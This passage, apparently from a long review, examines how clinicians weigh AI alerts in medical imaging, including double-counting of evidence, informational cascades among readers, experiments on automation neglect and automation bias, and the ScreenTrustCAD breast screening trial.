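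Doctors rarely calculate these thresholds, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the calculated values have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation they mention is that people may want to avoid regret as well as maximise expected benefit. B and H are also hard to quantify. The formula is most useful for showing what a dismissal assumes. A doctor who dismisses an alert at a probability of 8% is assuming that a missed case is less than about 11 times as bad as a needless test, and can ask whether that is true.

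### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose the benign context in the first example is that the patient is young. Software that reads only the image puts the probability at 27%, and the doctor correctly lowers it to 8%.

Now suppose the software already uses age and shows 8%. Its figures are calibrated for both young and old patients, so about 8% of the patients in either group who get this figure have the disease. If the doctor thinks "but she's only 35" and applies the ratio of 0.25 again, the probability falls to about 2%. That is below the 3% threshold, so the doctor dismisses an alert that deserved follow-up. The patient's age was correct and relevant, but the software had already allowed for it.

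The screen looks the same whether or not the software used the patient's age, so a doctor who doesn't know what the software uses can't tell whether to adjust the 8% for age. If the software ignored age, the 8% should become 2.2% and dismissing the alert is right, but if it used age, the 8% should stand and dismissal is a mistake.

Since EchoNext already takes age into account, a doctor who discounted its flag because the patient was 45 would risk counting age twice. The wildfire smoke isn't one of the program's inputs, so a doctor could discount the flag because of it without double counting, but would still have to decide how much the smoke explained.

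A list of the software's inputs would help, but it wouldn't settle every case. An X-ray contains signs of a person's age, such as the state of the bones, and software may learn to use them even if nobody enters a date of birth. The doctor needs to know how often the alerts are correct in patients similar to the one being assessed. If 8% of flagged patients under 40 have the disease, a doctor seeing a flagged 35-year-old shouldn't lower the estimate below 8% because of the patient's age.

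Many alerts show only a flag, without a probability. Suppose the software calculates a calibrated probability of disease from the image and the patient's age, and flags everyone above 5%. A flagged 35-year-old then has at least a 5% chance of disease, just as a flagged 70-year-old does, because the younger patient needed a more suspicious image to reach the cut-off. Dismissing the flag because disease is rare at 35 would ignore the fact that the software has already accounted for age.

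The prior can also already reflect the clinical fact used to dismiss the alert. Breast screening is mainly for women without symptoms, so the prevalence of cancer in a screening programme already reflects that most of the women feel well. A reader who starts from that prevalence and then lowers the probability of cancer because a woman has no lump is counting her lack of symptoms twice.

### The broken leg

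The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If you then learn that the professor has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data may not have included any, but a broken leg obviously makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

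The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is nearly decisive, it is easy to verify, and the formula doesn't include it. In the first example, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 would reduce the probability from 27% to about 0.4%, far below the threshold. A medical equivalent might be an ECG recorded with the electrodes in the wrong places, or a mark on a mammogram exactly where a surgeon operated last year. "She looks well" is much weaker evidence, because many people with early disease look well.

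Meehl used the example to concede a point to clinicians, but he didn't think it would help them much in practice. In a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a review of 136 studies comparing clinicians' judgment with statistical prediction. No more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinicians.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might do better than the formula if they overrode it less often, but said nobody had studied this adequately.

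An older objection is that statistics about groups can't tell you about an individual. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of doing so. He is certain either to reoffend or not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. Meehl accepted that every case is unique, but a doctor has to decide without knowing all the causes. Until someone finds a fact that sets the patient apart, the record of similar patients is the best guide available.

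Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. This matters more for software that reads a single image than it did in many older comparisons of clinicians with formulas, where both had much the same data.

Extra information is useful only if the clinician can tell when it is worth more than the software's. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper about college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people often combined their own judgment with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable.

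A model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps show how accurately a clinician must choose when to overrule the software. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases, the software is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the doctor is right in 8%, and only the software is right in 18%. The doctor should keep their own answer in the 8% and accept the software's in the 18%, but doesn't know which cases are which.

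Suppose the doctor defers to the software in half of the cases where only the software is right, and in a fifth of those where only the doctor is right. The final accuracy is 72% + 6.4% + 9% = 87.4%, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the software alone. To beat the software without changing how often they defer when only they are right, the doctor would have to defer in more than 64% of the cases where only the software is right.

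There are two separate ways to fall short. A doctor may accept too little advice overall, or may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Encouraging the doctor to trust the software more would help with the former but wouldn't cure the latter. In this example, a doctor who accepts right and wrong advice equally often can never do better than the software. (The model treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally serious, so it says nothing about where the threshold should be.)

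### Several readers with the same reasons

A second or third reader may catch a true alert that the first reader wrongly dismissed. Suppose three readers look at each alert, and any one of them can act on it. If each wrongly dismisses 30% of true alerts, independently of the others, all three dismiss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of true alerts.

Readers are seldom independent. Suppose the first reader dismisses 30% of true alerts, the second dismisses 70% of those, and the third dismisses 85% of the alerts that both dismissed. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 18%, of true alerts. That is more than six times the 2.7% they would miss if each independently dismissed 30%.

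A hospital might not notice this if it checked each reader separately. The second reader could dismiss only about 13% of the true alerts that the first accepted and still dismiss 30% of true alerts overall, so each reader's individual record would be the same as if the two were independent. The hospital would have to check whether they dismissed alerts for the same patients.

One cause of dependence is that the readers know the same facts about the patient. Suppose a quarter of patients with true alerts look well and have an obvious harmless explanation. Each reader dismisses 90% of alerts in that group and 10% in everyone else, or 30% overall. All three readers then dismiss about 18% of true alerts, even if none of them knows the others' decisions. Hiding the earlier opinions would not help here, because each reader is responding to the same reassuring facts. A reader who saw the image without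 those facts might help, but would also be more likely to act on false alerts.

Readers may also give an alert less attention because they know what an earlier colleague decided. If everyone in a department was also trained to see a certain sign as usually harmless, they will all tend to dismiss it, as the radiologist in Julie Kenny's case did after clinicians told him not to report every swirl. A reader from another hospital might not share the habit, but if the rule is standard everywhere, outside readers will make the same mistake.

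Dependence has the opposite effect when everyone has to agree before anyone acts on an alert. Suppose a nurse must pass an alert on before a doctor can consider it, and each of them dismisses 30% of true alerts. If they judge independently, they stop 51% of true alerts. If they always dismiss the same ones, they stop only 30%. Adding an independent reader therefore reduces the number of missed alerts if that reader can act on alerts others have dismissed, but increases it if the reader can only block them.

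A later reader's decision also depends on how much weight they give to earlier dismissals. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1%, which an alert raises to about 15%, and two readers have already dismissed the alert. The chance that both dismiss a false alert is 90%, and if they judge independently, the chance that both dismiss a true one is 9%. Their double dismissal then has a likelihood ratio of 9 ÷ 90 = 0.1, which lowers the probability of disease to 1.8%, so a third reader with a 3% threshold can reasonably dismiss the alert too.

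If the two readers shared the same reassuring story, as in the earlier example, they would both dismiss 21% of true alerts. The ratio is then 0.23 and the probability is 4.1%, so the third reader should follow up. The third reader also shouldn't lower the probability further because of the story. The colleagues' dismissals already reflect it, so that would count it twice, as in the earlier case with the software.

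### Informational cascades

Readers who can see earlier decisions may copy them for sensible reasons. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains such copying as an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best by following the people before them, whatever their own information suggests.

In the simplest version of their model, applied here to alerts, an alert is equally likely to be true or false, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Each reader forms a private impression that is right 75% of the time. The readers decide in turn, and each sees what the earlier readers decided but not why.

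The first reader follows their own impression. Suppose they think the alert is false and dismiss it. If the second reader has the same impression, they dismiss it too. If they have the opposite impression, the two cancel out, and the second reader might as well toss a coin.

Suppose the first two readers have both dismissed the alert. The third reader knows that the first reader's impression was against the alert and that the second reader's probably was too. Together these outweigh one impression in favour, so the third reader should dismiss the alert even if it looks true to them. Their decision gives the fourth reader no new information, so the fourth reader is in the same position. Everyone after that dismisses the alert, however many privately think it is true.

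If each reader's impression is right 75% of the time, the group ends up in a correct cascade about 81% of the time and a wrong one about 19%. Adding more readers to the end of the line barely helps. Three readers who decided separately and took a majority vote would be right 84% of the time, and nine would be right 95%.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar result and illustrated it with two restaurants. People start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Of 100 people, 99 have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person relies on the initial odds and chooses A. Everyone else also chooses A, although their combined information overwhelmingly favours B.

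In medicine, a single earlier dismissal may therefore be enough to start a cascade if the case was already slightly below the threshold for action. In discussing medical fashions, Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be wise not to tell a doctor giving a second opinion what the first doctor said.

Showing that cascades happen in medicine is harder. The 1992 paper's main medical example is the removal of children's tonsils. In England in 1938, the rate of removal was half the national rate in some regions and three times it in others, and the only factor anyone could identify was medical opinion. A cascade could explain that pattern, but so could shared training.

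*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a more direct example from research on patients waiting for a transplant. Some patients refused good kidneys because people ahead of them in the queue had already turned those kidneys down.

The model doesn't fit hospitals exactly, because there are usually only a few readers and they can talk to one another. Some are also more expert than others or, like the nurse in San Francisco, have better evidence than the people before them. Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on only the first few people's information. A cascade can end when one expert looks again or when everybody sees new evidence.

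In the model with 75% accuracy, the chance of a correct cascade rises from 81% to 98% if the whole group gets an average of ten extra pieces of public evidence over 1,000 decisions. An AI flag that appears after two readers have called a scan normal could be public evidence of this kind. But if the two read the scan separately, their agreement isn't a cascade and should carry weight with a third reader.

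Recording reasons would also help. The 2021 survey compares groups who see only each other's decisions with groups who also see the information behind them. When people see that information, evidence keeps building up and they eventually settle on the right choice. If a note reads "dismissed because of smoke exposure; cardiac marker not considered" instead of only "dismissed", the next reader can see what is missing.

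### What independent reading changes

Independent reading prevents cascades because each reader has to use their own impression. But a second doctor who knows the first opinion has more information and may well decide more accurately. The benefit of independence goes to whoever later combines the two opinions, who then has two separate pieces of evidence. In Banerjee's model, herding does no damage when there are only two people, because nobody decides after them. Hiding the first opinion therefore makes most sense when a later step, such as a consensus discussion, combines the opinions.

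*Beyond AI advice* compares two ways of using AI software. In one, the doctor sees the software's advice before deciding. In the other, the doctor and the software judge the case separately, and a second doctor decides if they disagree. With the earlier figures of 80% accuracy for doctors and 90% for the software, the second arrangement is right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the software alone and 87.4% for the advised doctor.

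This result depends on the second doctor being independent of the first. Suppose the second doctor is also right 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the first doctor is wrong, because both doctors find the same things reassuring. The tie-break arrangement's accuracy then falls to 86.4%, which is worse than following the software.

Consensus discussions in breast screening often have to settle this kind of disagreement. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that among women recalled after such discussions, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when a radiologist had. This could be because stronger evidence was needed to accept an AI flag, or because the AI's flags were more accurate to begin with.

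## Reader experiments: how much weight clinicians give to an AI flag

A researcher can't tell whether a clinician gave an AI flag the right weight without knowing what the clinician thought before seeing it, and hospital records rarely include this. In an experiment, the same clinician can judge the same prepared case with and without the AI result, and the researcher can compare both judgments with a known answer.

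Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions much too little weight. In several smaller experiments, clinicians followed wrong AI results and made mistakes they would often have avoided on their own. These findings are compatible, because a reader can give a tool too little weight overall and still be misled when it is wrong.

### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

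Agarwal and colleagues showed 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals to 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the clinical history they would normally have, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, gave a probability for each possible finding instead of a simple flag. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

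The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. CheXpert was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. It gave a patient with a finding a higher probability than a patient without it about 85% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that combining its predictions with the radiologists' estimates in the best possible way would raise this to 88%.

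The radiologists achieved none of this gain on average. Seeing the AI's predictions did shrink the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but they became more accurate only when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate.

The clinical history did reduce the average error, by 4.0%. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opaque patch on an X-ray that could be pus, blood or other fluid. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while no cough makes cancer more likely.

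The history had no detectable effect on how far the radiologists' estimates were from the AI's. If radiologists often used the history as a reason to disregard the AI, the gap should have widened. But this result is an average. A reassuring history could have moved some estimates away from the AI's while an alarming one moved others closer, and the two effects would cancel out.

### Measuring automation neglect

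In two of the three versions of the experiment, radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without AI. In one, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so they would forget what the AI had shown. In the other, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

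Agarwal and colleagues therefore had each radiologist's estimate before and after seeing the AI. They also worked out what estimate the evidence supported, based on how often a finding was present when the radiologist and the AI had given particular probabilities. They then fitted this equation:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

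Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly gives both terms a weight of 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own evidence nearly full weight.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 10% and then sees an AI result with a likelihood ratio of 18, based on evidence the radiologist hasn't used. The probability should rise to 67%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 23%. The radiologists' follow-up decisions suggest that they considered a needless follow-up about half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the threshold for follow-up at 33% by Pauker and Kassirer's formula. This radiologist would therefore dismiss a result that deserved follow-up.

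Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists' decisions worse when the AI was uncertain, and also when they had been confident on their own that a finding was absent. Automation neglect can't fully explain this. A reader who merely underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so seeing the prediction might do little good but couldn't make their decisions worse.

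Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also showed signal dependence neglect, meaning that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own estimate even though both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist counts it as further support and, with the estimated weights, raises the estimate to about 59%. But the AI has probably reacted to the same shadow. If it usually gives 60% for images that radiologists rate at 50%, then 30% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

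To test this explanation, they compared a model in which radiologists ignore the overlap with two in which radiologists allow for it. The first model fitted the data far better. It also reproduced an odd pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

The same explanation accounts for the lack of any average benefit, because the gains in some assessments and the losses in others almost cancel. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a reader in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's output raised the average error by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the overall average error was 0.22. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would push the reader the right way without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining assessments,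 where readers could overshoot, the error rose by 0.032.

The results held under several other definitions of the right answer, but Agarwal and colleagues did not register the comparison of models in advance. CheXpert also dates from 2019. The weights are averages across radiologists, 48% of whom did better with AI. Experience didn't reliably predict who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately tended to gain more.

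Giving the AI little weight may not be a reasoning error. The radiologists read about CheXpert's record and saw 50 examples of its output before they started, but a doctor might reasonably be cautious about a tool after so short an introduction. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misjudged how good the AI was. The difference matters for training, because better information about a tool's accuracy would help only if clinicians had misjudged it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice.

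### Following the AI when it is wrong

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI program. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the program had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

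For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They had no correct flag to dismiss in these cases, so if the AI misled them, it was by leaving the cancer unmarked. With AI, their eyes also paused on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, thinks the less frequent pauses explain the loss of sensitivity. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed about twice as many of these cancers.

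Readers correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly flagged women without AI and 39% with it. This is surprising, since a false mark should make a healthy woman look more suspicious. The scores may explain it, because the program marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a reader who is already worried about a region may find a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the mammogram of a healthy woman with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers picked out something for recall without AI, but only two did with it.

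The readers may also simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI had misled nobody. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first. The eye movements are some evidence against it, since *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that they changed only in cases where the AI was wrong.

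Taib and colleagues advise software makers to focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. This advice is sensible if following it adds few marks. But the median reading time was already 34 seconds for mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. More false marks could also cause alert fatigue.

Pesapane led an experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, and then with AI ratings plus a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists followed an altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own judgment, and changed a correct judgment towards it in 61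 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it afterwards.

When the rating came first, the two most experienced radiologists were misled 30.0% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced. With only two people in each group, this difference could easily reflect the individuals rather than their experience. A shift of one category also wouldn't always change what happens to the patient, so these figures don't measure the share of women who would be needlessly recalled or wrongly sent home.

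*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two experiments with physicians in Spain to test whether clinicians notice an AI's mistakes over time as they see how their patients do. There were over 200 physicians, according to the OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026). An AI system labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment, and the physicians decided whether to give it. The labels were wrong, because in the first experiment the treatment worked moderately well, and equally so in both groups, and in the second it didn't work at all.

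The physicians trusted the labels in both experiments, even though the patients' recoveries contradicted them. In the second experiment, they didn't realise the treatment was useless. One possible reason is that a doctor who treats everyone labelled as sensitive never sees how such patients do without treatment. Dismissed alerts create a similar problem, since few lead to a follow-up test.

### How the same reader makes both errors

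An older experiment shows both errors in the same people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, they rated 79.7% correctly, so they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Across the 40 mammograms, this works out to about 62% correct, compared with the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

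Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, or about 71% overall. They were much better than inexperienced readers at resisting wrong suggestions but hardly better at accepting right ones.

The experiments also measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists gave to a fairly accurate AI across all kinds of cases. Experiments on automation bias concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong, so almost any influence it has in those cases is harmful.

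Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 40%, above the 33% threshold for follow-up, and then sees a strongly reassuring AI result with a likelihood ratio of 1/18. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the probability drops to about 25% and the radiologist doesn't follow up. If the finding is there, the AI has caused a miss, even though the radiologist gave its result only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would. Someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have made the same mistake with more confidence, since their estimate would have fallen to about 4%.

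Following wrong advice therefore doesn't prove that a clinician trusts the AI too much, because that depends on how often the same willingness to follow advice would have helped when the AI was right. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, described the problem as being "stuck between distrust and dependence."

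### Boxes and saved results

If readers find it hard to tell good advice from bad, the way software presents its results might help them. An early experiment, run from 2020 to 2022, tested two aspects of presentation. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided each time whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

The researchers chose the sham AI's results and made 12 of them wrong, giving 4 patients with cancer a "normal" result and 8 without it an "abnormal" one. In one session the researchers said that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would delete it. In the last session the result again stayed in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious region in every "abnormal" X-ray. One radiologist partly saw through the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five.

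The table shows how often the radiologists made mistakes on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed after a wrong "normal" | Needless scans after a wrong "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists were more likely to follow up a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged if a box showed them where it was. For false flags, the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that a box makes radiologists less likely to act on them.

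Radiologists also missed fewer cancers after a wrong "normal" result in the session with boxes, with the rate falling from 33.0% to 20.7%. This is harder to explain, because X-rays marked "normal" had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left more for the others. But five radiologists read only four of these X-rays each, so the drop amounts to two or three of 20 readings. The session with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times.

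Marks may be more useful to doctors who aren't imaging specialists. In an experiment led by Susanne Gaube, AI annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians, but radiologists improved only slightly (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*). It is unclear whether a box can also make a false flag more convincing. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* doesn't answer this, because its main analysis covers three readers and only boxes that marked a real abnormality.

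Keeping the AI result on file increased the rate at which radiologists wrongly accepted AI flags from 80.5% to 86.0%, perhaps because they feared that a recorded disagreement could be used against them in court. The increase in needless scans is statistically significant but amounts to about two readings out of 40. There was no clear effect on missed cancers. Deleting results might also make correct flags easier to dismiss, and it would leave the hospital no record for reviewing disagreements between its radiologists and the AI.

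### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the software. In Pesapane's experiment, adding one roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed the altered ratings, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced readers improved most.

The true effect may be smaller. For ratings shown first, the odds of following a wrong rating fell by about 62% based on the raw counts, but by 44% in the researchers' adjusted analysis. The heatmap session also came last, so the radiologists were seeing the same 200 mammograms for a third time. Some may have learned by then that the AI's ratings were sometimes wrong.

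AuntMinnieEurope's account gives a single rate for all the altered ratings, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps mainly prevented wrongful acceptances or missed cancers. Their effect on wrongful dismissals is also uncertain, because a heatmap that makes readers more sceptical could lead them to reject correct ratings too. On the unaltered ratings, radiologists with AI and heatmaps were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 86.2% when they read alone, so they were clearly not rejecting everything. But isolating the heatmaps' effect would require a comparison with the same AI ratings shown without heatmaps.

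Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong result more convincing. An explanation could instead show similar past cases with known diagnoses. Comparing the image with these cases might help the reader judge whether marks like this one usually turn out to be cancer, which a heatmap can't show. Pesapane's experiment tested only heatmaps, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation better prevents wrongful dismissals.

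### Reading the case before seeing the AI result

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI result, calling this the easiest way to avoid anchoring on the AI's answer. His own experiment gives this advice little support. Radiologists went along with a wrong rating almost as often when they had already made a judgment (33.9%) as when they hadn't (36.1%).

The protection may be even weaker. The 33.9% is the share of all 180 readings in which radiologists changed a correct judgment to an incorrect one. If some of their first judgments were already wrong, they gave up more than 33.9% of the correct ones.

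Reading first could also increase wrongful dismissals, if readers become attached to their first opinion. But some readers use the AI to catch what they missed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI result. Their reasons for changing a rating were split about equally between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. These residents may have become surer of a rating without looking at the image again.

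A first opinion is still worth recording for any colleague who reviews the case later. Another option is to show the AI's findings only on request. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, a team led by Jessie Gommers is comparing this with showing them as soon as a reader opens the case.

### Stating the AI's confidence or withholding its prediction

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports Dratsch's suggestion that showing a probability with each AI result could reduce automation bias. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw such probabilities. They benefited from predictions close to zero, but they tended to raise their own estimates too far when the AI gave a probability in the middle range. This probably led to more wrongful acceptances. The experiment can't isolate the effect of showing probabilities, though, because nobody saw the AI's results without them.

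Readers can also misunderstand an AI score. As Pesapane points out, a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. A general warning about AI errors doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overreliance. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable.

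If uncertain predictions do harm, the software could withhold them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to decide who should read each X-ray. They found that the AI alone or a radiologist alone should handle most cases, and that a radiologist should rarely see the AI's prediction. Even if missing a finding were extremely harmful, radiologists would be needed in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they would work without AI. This figure is for a single finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, whereas a radiologist normally checks an X-ray for many things at once.

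The calculation also assumes that a radiologist who knows the AI has withheld its prediction reads a case the same way as one who never had AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what radiologists expect of the cases they receive. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) provides direct evidence of a problem, since withholding predictions increased missed diagnoses even though it reduced the harm from automation bias overall.

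A likely explanation is that clinicians take the absence of an AI result as a sign that nothing is wrong. Withholding a prediction can keep them from following a wrong one, but it may falsely reassure them instead. A miss of this kind is just as bad for the patient as a wrongly dismissed alert. Software that withholds a prediction should at least say so clearly and explain that the case may be difficult. An experiment could easily test whether such a message would prevent the extra misses.

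### Prepared cases and real patients

Cancer was far more common in these experiments than in a screening programme. Half of Pesapane's mammograms showed cancer, as did 40 of the 60 in the eye-tracking experiment. In an experiment by Gommers and colleagues, 75 of the 150 women had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. A reader who notices that cancers are common has good reason to act on a flag. In real screening, most flags are false, and people also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* investigates). Wrongful dismissals are therefore probably more common in practice than in the laboratory.

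It is harder to say whether automation bias is more or less common in practice. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 eye-tracking cases, far more than any hospital would tolerate, so readers had many more chances to repeat its errors. But they had little time to become complacent. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers who are used to an AI performing well may not notice if it gets worse after a software update.

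The readers also knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm any patients, though this probably didn't make much difference to effort in Agarwal's experiment. The radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But this kind of experiment leaves out the interruptions of a real shift, and the reader can't phone the referring doctor with a question.

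Clinical context is the biggest omission from these experiments. The radiologists in the experiment on boxes had no patient histories. The four readers in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* were denied clinical information to avoid biasing them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 residents worked from written reports on 15 fictional patients generated by ChatGPT.

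Removing clinical context makes it easier to measure how an AI result affects the way clinicians read an image, but it also removes their usual reason for dismissing the result. Agarwal and colleagues did provide real histories, but they tested the effect of having any history, without comparing reassuring histories with worrying ones. To measure how often reassuring context causes a wrongful dismissal, researchers would need to show different readers the same correctly flagged image, some with a reassuring history and some with none, and compare how often each group dismissed the flag.

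## Breast screening: AI flags that pass through several readers

Breast screening programmes supply much of what the reader experiments lack. The women are real, several clinicians judge each mammogram, and researchers can often find out later who was right. Each reader enters a decision before anyone discusses the case, so the records show who flagged a mammogram and who called it normal. Registries then pick up the cancers that appear later. Norway's registry is close to 100% complete for breast cancer, according to Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*

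Breast screening readers have less clinical context than emergency department clinicians, because most of the women screened feel well. They have earlier mammograms, some medical history and their colleagues' opinions. Those opinions matter a great deal when only the AI flagged a mammogram, because none of the colleagues who read it saw a reason to flag it.

### The ScreenTrustCAD trial

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial with the most detailed records, held at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI program called Insight MMG read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. The program scored each examination and flagged any that scored 53.4 or higher. If either radiologist or the program flagged an examination,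 two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, held a consensus discussion and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score, an outline of each suspicious region and the woman's medical history.

Among 55,581 women, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The radiologist and AI together flagged 21% more examinations than the two radiologists did, but this led to 4% fewer recalls because radiologists dismissed so many of the AI's flags in consensus discussions. Most of those dismissals were presumably right and spared many healthy women a recall.

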